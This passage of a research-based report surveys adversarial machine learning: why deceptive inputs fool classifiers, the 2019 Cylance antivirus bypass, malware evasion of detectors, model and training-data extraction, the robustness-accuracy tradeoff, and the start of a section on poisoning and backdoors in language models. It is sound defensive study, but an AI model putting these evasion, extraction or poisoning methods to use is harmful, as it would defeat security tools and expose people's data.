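*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some deceptive inputs carry no such information and instead exploit quirks of a single model. Nakkiran altered pictures so that they fooled one model but not a group of ten others trained for the same task. The pictures fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but a freshly trained model only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for pictures made by the standard method. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new model got only 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs right.

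Such quirks can arise even in a trivial task. Nakkiran trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some random noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but the network, which was trained until it also fitted the wrong labels, failed on changes of 0.01.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all deceptive inputs come from useful patterns. Their point was that fixing a model's quirks would not remove the ones that do, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds in the same models. They checked whether each deceptive input also affected four copies of the target trained from different random starting points. A large share of the smallest changes that worked exploited quirks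 of the target alone, while larger changes mostly altered patterns that the copies also used.

Attacks that exploit a single model's quirks look easier to counter. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured deceptive pictures designed to fool one model but not its copies, the model returned to the correct answer about 86 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent for standard deceptive pictures. The attacks had not allowed for these transformations, so an attacker who expected them might do better.

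Neither account explains what happens inside the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism, and suggest that networks are vulnerable because they represent more concepts than they can keep separate. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal values. Once there are more concepts than values, some directions must overlap, so activating one concept slightly activates others. Suppose 50 unrelated concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the network's reading for "cat", perhaps as much as a real cat would. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many of these concepts at once.

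Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks with more overlap were more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deceptive inputs by training on them, reduced the overlap. For a real image classifier, they had only indirect measurements. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) closely predicted successful attacks on artificial networks from the overlaps, and found a similar structure in attacks on image classifiers. They conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

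### Why a deception fools other models

A deceptive input transfers when it also fools models other than the one the attacker prepared it on. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because models trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses one of those patterns affects all the models. They tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's quirks fit the same explanation, since they hardly transferred and new models learned almost nothing from them.

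Training on similar data can also lead networks to arrange their overlapping concepts in similar ways. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, the rate at which attacks transferred from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 percent as these arrangements became more alike.

A company that publishes one version of a model and deploys another relies on the two being different enough that attacks built on the public version fail against the deployed one. Nasr and colleagues tried several ways of making Gmail's private file-type model differ from the public one, including a secret choice of which parts of each file the model reads. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies with different guesses at the secret could still succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

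The version that Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key before the model sees it. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many. More rounds would make the model much less accurate. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker with 512 copies of the model, each trained with a different key, gained little from them. The defense does not protect against someone who obtains the key or can make a very large number of queries to the real system.

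### What repeated queries reveal

If the two-feature filter reported its scores, an outsider who knew that it used a weighted sum could copy it with three queries. A file with a = 0 and b = 0 scores 0, so there is no constant term. A file with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 3, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 scores −4, so the weights are 3 and −4. If the filter only blocks or accepts files, the outsider needs more queries to find where the answer changes, and can't distinguish 3a − 4b from 6a − 8b. But both rules have the same boundary, so either copy is just as useful for preparing deceptive inputs.

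An attacker can't solve for the parameters of a large neural network so easily. Model extraction usually involves sending the network many inputs, recording its answers, and training a substitute on them. Queries can also reveal a missing detail about a private model. In Nasr and colleagues' work, an attacker could send test files to narrow down which parts of a file the private model read, and then needed less computing power to find deceptions that also worked on that model.

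A model's answers can also reveal its training data. A model is often more confident about examples it trained on than about similar new ones, and an attacker can use the difference to guess whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, correctly guessing that a patient's record was included reveals the diagnosis. Generative models may reproduce the data itself. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, then looked for passages to which it assigned unusually high probability. They recovered more than 600 passages of training text, some containing names and contact details.

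Attackers don't have to do all the probing themselves. Hoffman points out that many groups watch one another's successes and failures, and that a lesson from one defender's model may apply to another's. Defenders have an advantage because probing takes repeated attempts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examines deployed systems with millions of users and reports that attacks seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew every component. It recommends that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

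### The Cylance bypass of 2019

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product. In July 2019 they published their finding that adding certain character sequences to malware usually made it pass as harmless. The project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384.

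In Cylance's internal tests, the antivirus bypass worked 50 percent of the time. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, concluded that an attacker would need little effort whatever the exact success rate. The method didn't require rewriting the malware, so even unskilled attackers could use it.

Cylance rejected the researchers' description of a "universal bypass" and said the problem arose only in limited circumstances. On 21 July, three days after publication, it issued an automatic update that added tamper checks to the software that reads each file, enabled the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Removing those features meant giving up part of what the model had learned, but Cylance could not remove everything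 an attacker might use.

Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that it had fully fixed the vulnerability. The Center expected the update to stop the published character sequences from working and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still allow tampering. It based that judgement on attacks against image and face recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made them harder to manipulate. Nasr and colleagues' work on Gmail has since provided some evidence, though for a different kind of file classifier.

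Ashkenazy and Zini recommended using machine learning mainly for unfamiliar files and confirming its answers with older methods. Ashkenazy thought that products from Symantec and Trend Micro were less exposed because they depended less on a model, but the pair had not tested them.

### Malware still has to work

A malware author can't change a file's bytes freely, because the file must still open and do its damage. A PDF has to begin with certain characters, for example, and many formats contain lengths and pointers that must agree with the rest of the file. Someone attacking an image classifier in a laboratory, by contrast, can change any pixel.

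Having to keep the file working turned out to be a weak constraint on attacks against file-type models. Nasr and colleagues limited their changes to places such as comments, file names and unused fields, and still succeeded with all seven formats they tried, from PDFs to Office documents. They estimate that most common binary formats have more than 1,000 free bytes among the first 2,048. They ran only some of the altered files to confirm that the malicious function survived.

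Detectors that monitor a program's behaviour are harder to fool, since the attacker has to change that behaviour without breaking the malware. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on such detectors that preserved the malware's function in 89 percent of cases. The malware may also have still worked in some of the other 11 percent, because programs don't always behave identically from one run to the next.

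Attackers face further limits when the target is a network intrusion detector. An intruder who sends extra packets also changes the number of bytes and perhaps the length of the connection, so they can't change these features independently. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that outsiders normally have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it.

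Other checks can stop an input that has fooled the model. Nasr and colleagues removed the file extension from their PDF to get it through Gmail, because Gmail appeared to send anything ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner. They also started with a sample that popular antivirus scanners had failed to detect. A recipient may have trouble opening a file without an extension, although this one opened normally on one version of Linux.

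These obstacles may help explain why Apruzzese and colleagues, in their study of real attackers, found no real case of an engineered deceptive input in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Evtimov and colleagues likewise concluded that small, carefully computed changes to inputs were not a significant concern for deployed systems, and that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. The weaknesses they found often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

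### Thirteen defences that failed

The study of 13 defences that Hoffman cites is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). All 13 had appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, and the researchers reduced the accuracy of every one under attack to well below what its designers had reported. In most cases, the defended model was no more robust than an undefended one.

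In 2017 almost no designers tested their defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one built to defeat that particular defence. By 2020 nearly all did, including almost all of those in the study. But many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it properly to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

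One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an input then made the internal values jump, which destroyed the gradient information that standard attacks use. Without it, these attacks find few deceptive inputs, though more may exist. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks that use only a model's outputs sometimes succeed where gradients are uninformative.

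Many combinations of adversarial training with a new defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, although several designers had claimed that the combination was stronger than either method by itself. If the attack used in training rarely finds deceptive inputs, the model learns little about how to resist them.

A robustness score therefore measures only how a model did against the attacks someone tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so their result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. They also left open whether some of the ideas could work in another form.

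### Image and malware classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers remain far less reliable under attack than on ordinary pictures. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 61.6 percent of photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent in 2024 with larger models and more training data. Even at that rate, a model under attack misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures in a task with only ten classes.

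Cleaning the training data has not proved a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues also built a set of pictures that contained mostly robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the model withstood changes of 8/255 on only 2.0 percent of photographs. They found that fragile features remained in the training pictures.

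Results for malware depend heavily on the classifier being attacked. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used existing tools to alter tens of thousands of malicious Windows programs. In their two collections, 98.35 and 92.20 percent of the altered files evaded EMBER, a research classifier trained on files from 2018. But EMBER was already weak on the original files, recognising only 42.1 percent of those used for the first collection and 73.4 percent of those used for the second, and the researchers kept files it had missed before alteration.

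Commercial products combine a model with other checks. *PhantomCall* (2026) tested 5,029 programs, altered to fool research classifiers, on antivirus products installed in April 2026. Between 14 and 18 percent got past each of the three commercial engines. The attack changed how a program's functions call one another, but not the text, imported functions or behaviour that those engines also examine.

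An attacker who prepares files against the commercial product itself may do much better. Košťál and Jureček collected the success rates that the developers of earlier attack tools reported.

| Tool | Against research classifiers | Against commercial antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | 53.84% on EMBER, 11.41% on MalConv | 2.31% on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% | 32–48% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% on EMBER | 92.63% and 98.52% on two products |

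The rows come from separate tests with different files and products, so they can't be used to rank the tools fairly. AMG learned its changes by attacking EMBER, and they worked poorly against other detectors. MalwareTotal's results are a reason not to treat a commercial product's other checks as a guarantee. But MalwareTotal can pack files, which also works against older scanners, so its success is not purely a failure of machine learning.

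Newer training data has helped with ordinary malware. A classifier released in 2025 with EMBER2024, a collection of more recent files, detected 94.48 percent of malicious files while raising false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones. It did much worse on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had initially missed.

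## What robustness costs in accuracy

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences against deceptive inputs, but it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about whether that loss is unavoidable or comes from current methods.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make a model's average loss as small as possible:

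min over θ of E[L(x, y; θ)].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y, and E is the average over inputs. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[max over x′ in A(x) of L(x′, y; θ)].

A(x) is the set of all versions of x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. For images, it usually contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compare the two objectives and note that the right set depends on the task. A model trained on one set may have no protection against changes outside it.

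The malicious file scored 0.2 on the two-feature filter, 3a − 4b, until small changes brought it below zero. Ordinary training counts the original file as a success because the filter blocks it, while adversarial training counts it as a failure because those small changes get it through. Adversarial training therefore adjusts the weights to keep malicious files above zero by a wider margin.

No simple formula gives the worst version of an input to a neural network. Developers therefore search for a change to the input that raises the loss, usually by following the gradient, and then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered input. Repeating the search before every adjustment makes training considerably slower.

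### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple task in which the loss of accuracy is provably unavoidable. Each input belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, which could stand for malicious and harmless files. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η for one class and −η for the other.

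Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature then points to the right class only about 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its centre lies three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right about 99.9 percent of the time. For the best ordinary accuracy, a model should therefore rely on the weak features and largely ignore the reliable one.

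Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is tiny compared with the natural spread of the weak features, and it cannot turn the reliable feature from 1 into −1. But it can move the average of a malicious file's weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, the average for a harmless file. Under this attack, a model that uses only that average is right about 0.1 percent of the time.

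Even a more sophisticated model can't solve the problem by using both kinds of feature and switching to the reliable one when an attack seems likely, because most altered malicious files have the same features as some harmless ones. Out of 1,000 harmless files, 50 have a first feature that wrongly points to malware and weak features that correctly point to harmless. Out of 1,000 malicious files that an attacker has altered, 950 have the same combination. A model that misjudges only 1 percent of harmless files can label at most 10 of those 50 as malicious. It therefore catches at most a fifth of the 950 altered files, or 190, which is 19 percent of the attacker's 1,000.

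The general theorem concerns robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still gets right after the attacker has made the worst allowed change. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99 percent ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent. In this task, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95 percent on both. Compared with the 99 percent classifier, it loses four points of ordinary accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy.

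The two training objectives lead to opposite ends of this range. Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives a standard type of linear classifier more than 99 percent ordinary accuracy but less than 1 percent robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p on both measures. More data would not change the bound, because it applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution of the inputs.

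They also trained neural networks on real images, using training sets of different sizes. When examples were scarce, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered copies served as extra examples. As the training sets grew, this benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. The reduction was larger when the networks had to withstand larger changes to the images.

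### Limited models and limited data

In *SoK*, an earlier survey of machine-learning security, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) argued that robustness and accuracy conflict when developers must choose from a limited family of models, such as linear ones, and have limited data. The two do not conflict in principle, because a perfect classifier would give the right answer to every possible input, so nobody could fool it.

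Papernot and colleagues put this into a theorem. Suppose an attacker is present with probability q and can shift the inputs so that even the best model in the family has a loss at least α₀ higher than the best loss on ordinary inputs. Then no model in the family can have an expected loss below

(best ordinary loss) + qα₀.

If the best ordinary loss is 2 percent, the attack adds 10 points, and an attacker is present a quarter of the time, the expected loss is at least 4.5 percent. The result also covers defenders who choose at random among several models. It does not show how often such attacks exist. The definition of an effective attack assumes that the whole family does worse on the shifted inputs, and the theorem is mostly a consequence of that assumption.

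A richer family of models can reduce the loss because it can follow a more complicated boundary between the classes. Papernot and colleagues also proved this, but cautioned that an attacker may find an effective attack against the richer family as well, and that richer models need more data to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training set.

Schmidt and colleagues found that robustness can require more data even when the model is simple. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), they studied two classes of inputs, each scattered around its own average, in a setting where one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Random noise in that example gives the model slightly wrong weights for many features. These errors largely cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. To be robust, the model needs enough examples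 to average out the noise. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), the number required grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of features. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, √d is about 55, though the actual number of examples also depends on constants.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, studied a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes and knows exactly how each class is distributed, so a shortage of data is not a factor. Its sensitivity is how quickly its accuracy changes when an attacker shifts those distributions. Under mild conditions, moving the classifier's cutoffs slightly away from their most accurate positions can reduce its sensitivity but also lowers its accuracy. The loss is very small at first, because accuracy is nearly flat around its peak. Their numerical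 results suggest that the best available compromise depends on the data and that tuning cannot improve it. They expect the same to hold for more complicated problems but have not proved it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) turned the compromise into a training method called TRADES, which they describe in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a model's errors under attack into two parts:

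robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms, one that rewards correct answers and one that pushes the boundary away from the data. Developers can give the second term more weight if they expect more attacks. This training method won the final round of a 2018 competition on attacking and defending image classifiers.

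### Are real classes far enough apart?

In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued that the tradeoff is not inherent in common image tasks. They found that pictures of different classes in several standard collections differed by much more than the changes researchers usually allow an attacker to make. If so, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist for those pictures.

Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the attacker can change a picture by less than r. A classifier could compare the altered picture with every possible genuine picture and copy the label of the nearest one. The original is less than r from the altered picture, and every picture from another class is more than r from it, so the label is always right. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it requires an attacker who can make one class look exactly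 like the other.

No one can store every possible picture, and with an ordinary training set the nearest example may well belong to the wrong class. The argument therefore proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't show how to find it. Yang and colleagues concluded that training may be at fault. The methods that made networks most robust also tended to widen the gap between the networks' results on training pictures and on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed the gap.

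This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, since a robust classifier can exist and still take far more data to learn. It also fits the view of Papernot and colleagues that the tension between accuracy and robustness comes from the limits of learners. Tsipras and colleagues allowed that perfectly accurate and robust classifiers may exist for some tasks, but replied that current models could still get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part when training kept them from using those features. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to recognize real classes from features people could not see, supports this account of current models.

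Separation between the collected pictures also does not prove that the classes are separated, because an ambiguous picture that nobody collected may lie between two that are far apart. The assumption that classes are separated is even harder to defend in security, where a malicious program can differ from a harmless one in a few instructions.

### The gap on current benchmarks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests published robust models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It reports each model's ordinary and robust accuracy but does not show what a model without robust training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 models on four of the leaderboard's tracks. The table lists the most robust model on each track beside the most accurate ordinary model.

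| Pictures and allowed change | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

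CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. The total change in the second row is the straight-line distance between two pictures, with each treated as a list of numbers.

On the first track, the most robust model has a natural error of 6.4 percent and a boundary error of 18.3 percent under Zhang and colleagues' decomposition. The model correctly classifies the original versions of most pictures that an attacker can make it misjudge, but these originals lie too close to its decision boundary.

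The best ordinary models often use different designs from the robust ones, which accounts for part of the difference between the first and last columns. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design, where published figures allowed it. The robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on the first track, 4.0 on the second, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker models. The figures for the ordinary models come from several sources with different training recipes, so small differences mean little.

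The average ordinary accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024. On the first CIFAR-10 track, the best result came from a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it was only 4.3 points behind the best ordinary model. The newest entry in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so the comparison may miss more recent progress. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that makes networks more robust but still brings a modest loss of ordinary accuracy, which the paper calls a common tradeoff.

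Larger models and more data help, but they may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues used both to improve results on CIFAR-10, and also estimated how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and computing power. Their curves levelled off near 90 percent. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy on the altered pictures would also level off near 90 percent, because some of the changes made a picture look like something else. So even with changes of 8/255, the classes are not perfectly separated, and 100 percent would be the wrong target.

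### What a certificate guarantees

Leaderboard scores depend on the attacks someone tried, whereas certified robustness comes from a proof that no allowed change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which its answer is correct and has such a proof. Both conditions matter because, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Robustness*, a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but useless.

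A proof that a model is robust on one input may not hold for a slightly different input that lies closer to the decision boundary. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is robust on 70 percent of one test set but only 40 percent of another from the same source. They propose a stricter measure, which also requires the model's answer to be stable for every input in a small neighbourhood of each test input. For models made of decision trees, they developed an analysis, independent of the test set, that finds regions where no allowed change to an input can alter the model's answer.

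The same analysis can make a classifier withhold a label outside those regions. Two inputs that are close enough together then never receive conflicting labels, although one may receive no label. But someone still has to handle the unlabeled inputs, for example by deciding whether to deliver a file that a malware filter didn't label.

For large image classifiers, the best-known way of obtaining certificates is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one label wins a share p of the votes, no change of total size below

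σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. If 97.7 percent of the copies get the same label, it is 2, and the certificate extends to a distance of 2σ. Because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, there remains a small, known chance that a certificate is wrong.

Adding more noise lets smoothing certify predictions against larger changes, but it also hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy was 67 percent with the least noise they used and 44 percent with four times as much. At the lowest noise level, the model had 49 percent certified accuracy against changes of total size 0.5. Smoothing also takes much more computing power, because the system has to classify many noisy copies of the input to answer a single query.

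### Hardening a detector of malware traffic

Hoffman illustrates the choice between accuracy and robustness with two hypothetical self-driving cars. Under normal conditions, one crashes once per million miles but is easier to fool, while the other crashes ten times per million miles but is more robust. Even if the second car were immune to attack, it would be safer only if attacks on the first caused more than nine extra crashes per million miles. In cyber defence, ordinary inputs also include attacks, because most malware authors don't try to fool the model. A hardened detector may catch more of the carefully disguised malware but less of the rest.

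Novo and Morla (2020) measured this effect in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*. Their detector looked for connections between infected computers and the servers that send them commands. Because the contents were encrypted, it classified each connection using 86 measurements, such as duration and number of packets. It was right 95 percent of the time on unaltered traffic and missed 2.7 percent of the malicious connections.

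An attack that could change all 86 measurements raised the detector's miss rate to 95 percent, but real malware could not make all of those changes. Novo and Morla therefore also tested keeping connections open longer, which an attacker could do without rewriting the malware. When they applied this change to recorded traffic, the miss rate was 26.1 percent.

They then trained hardened versions of the detector on both original and altered traffic. Each version caught nearly all traffic altered in the way it had been trained on, but every version did slightly worse than the original detector on unaltered traffic. Accuracy there fell to as low as 91 percent, and the share of malicious traffic missed rose to as much as 6 percent, about twice the original detector's rate.

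That might be acceptable in exchange for protection against disguised traffic, but the protection was narrow. Hardening the detector against changes to all 86 measurements made it slightly worse against a cruder attack, in which the researchers multiplied a connection's duration by a hundred. The hardened version missed 97.6 percent of these connections, while the original missed 91.9 percent.

Novo and Morla also repeated the cycle of attack and hardening five times, with three ways of choosing the training data. When each new detector trained on harmless traffic and only the latest altered traffic, it missed between 99.8 and 100 percent of the original malicious connections from the second round on. Adding the original malware back solved that problem but left the detectors vulnerable to some attacks from other rounds. Keeping the altered traffic from every round worked best. Those detectors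 missed few earlier attacks and between 3.1 and 8.3 percent of unaltered malware. However, the training set grew each time, which may be impractical over many rounds.

The traffic came from malware running in isolated test environments, and the researchers used equal numbers of malicious and normal connections. On a real network, almost all connections are harmless, so false alarms matter much more. Even before hardening, the detector wrongly flagged 7.3 percent of normal connections, or 73,000 in every million.

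### Malware detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Some detectors give up accuracy in a more predictable way. A monotonic classifier counts only evidence that a file is malicious, so adding content to the file can never lower its suspicion score. This stops attackers from disguising malware by adding text, which worked against Cylance.

To make the two-feature filter monotonic, its developers would have to drop the negative term, −4b, which lowers a file's score when it contains text from well-known programs. They would also have to replace the first feature, a, the share of the file that is compressed, because an attacker can lower it by padding the file with other material. They could use the number of compressed bytes instead, which padding cannot reduce. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) states the general rule that if an attacker can only increase the features,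 and the score never falls when a feature rises, the detector is provably robust against that attacker. The paper also proves that any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features.

The monotonic filter is worse at recognizing legitimate software. A legitimate installer may look suspicious because it is heavily compressed, but also contain plenty of familiar text. The original filter uses that text to clear the installer, but the monotonic filter cannot. Its developers must either accept more false alarms or raise the blocking threshold and let more malware through.

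Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in *More Is Never Less*, using 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated with 400 newly labelled apps a month, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Simulated attackers added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. The strongest attacker knew everything about the detector and always chose the piece that lowered its score most.

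The results below use the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Evasion is the share of detected malware that the strongest attacker could disguise.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | Evasion, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version | Evasion, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 | 0% |
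| Decision trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 | 0% |
| Herzog and colleagues' new design | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 | 0% |

The monotonic versions lost between 20 and 65 percent of their F1 scores. MalSets, the monotonic version of the new design, lost the least. Most detectors add up evidence from all of an app's features, so many weak signs that an app is harmless can outweigh one strong sign that it is malicious. For each characteristic it has learned to detect, MalSets keeps only the strongest signal from any single feature, so adding harmless features cannot weaken that signal.

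MalSets also reads features that did not exist when it was trained. The other detectors in the table use a fixed list of 10,000 features, such as permissions and the names of system functions, and ignore everything else. 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

A longer list of features matters particularly to monotonic detectors. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic detector cannot flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32 percent of the malware when detectors use the fixed list and 3 percent when they use every feature. About a third of this malware therefore lacks the separation that Yang and colleagues found between classes of pictures, but much of the overlap arises because the detector examines so little of each app.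 Better features can reduce the accuracy lost to robustness in a way that a better training method cannot.

Whether robustness is worth the remaining loss of accuracy depends on the share of attackers who try to disguise their malware, which is the probability q in Papernot and colleagues' theorem. With no such attackers, the ordinary version of the new design had an F1 score of 48.1, against 38.4 for the monotonic version. Herzog and colleagues then had the strongest attacker alter every malicious app, and let the detectors learn from some of the altered apps each month. The ordinary version's score fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until an app no longer looked doubtful enough to send to a human analyst. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4 in both cases.

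The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker may still remove or disguise the features that reveal the malware, or corrupt the detector's training data. Hoffman reported in 2021 that Microsoft's antivirus service used three monotonic models, which resisted camouflage but detected significantly less malware overall than a model without the constraint. Microsoft ran them alongside other kinds of detector, which could catch some of the malware that the monotonic models missed.

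## Corrupting training data and borrowed models

A monotonic detector still has to learn from labelled files which features point to malware, so anyone who supplies some of those files can influence what it learns. Attackers can poison a model before its release, or afterwards if it keeps learning in use. Before release, they usually must plant examples without knowing who will train on them or how.

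### How planted examples change a model

Suppose a malware filter learns from 10,000 labelled files by counting. Of these, 2,000 are compressed, and 1,600 of the compressed files are malicious, so the filter treats a compressed file as 80 percent likely to be malware. An attacker who adds 50 harmless compressed files to the training data lowers that figure only to 78 percent (1,600 out of 2,050).

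If the planted files also contain an unusual string that appears in no other file, the filter learns about the string only from the attacker and treats it as a perfect sign that a file is harmless. Adding ten times as much unpoisoned data would dilute the change to the compression figure but would not weaken the effect of the string, because none of that data contains it. Cylance's detector had learned exploitable signs of harmlessness from genuine software, whereas a poisoner creates one deliberately.

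Training adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce the loss on every example, whether planted or legitimate. Planted examples can therefore cause general damage, a targeted error or a backdoor. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives switched labels as a way to degrade overall performance, and contrasts this with backdoors, which preserve accuracy on clean inputs. A targeted error makes the model misjudge one chosen subject, such as a family of malware or a company's products, without needing a trigger.

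General damage takes a lot of poison, because the planted examples compete with all the honest ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text of which a known share ε was corrupt. They measured the damage Δ as the relative rise in perplexity, which is how unexpected a model finds each token of a text. On clean text, the damage roughly followed

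Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. If a is 1, halving the share of poison halves the damage. Developers can also notice this kind of damage in ordinary tests, which a backdoor would pass.

### From 1 percent of the data to 250 documents

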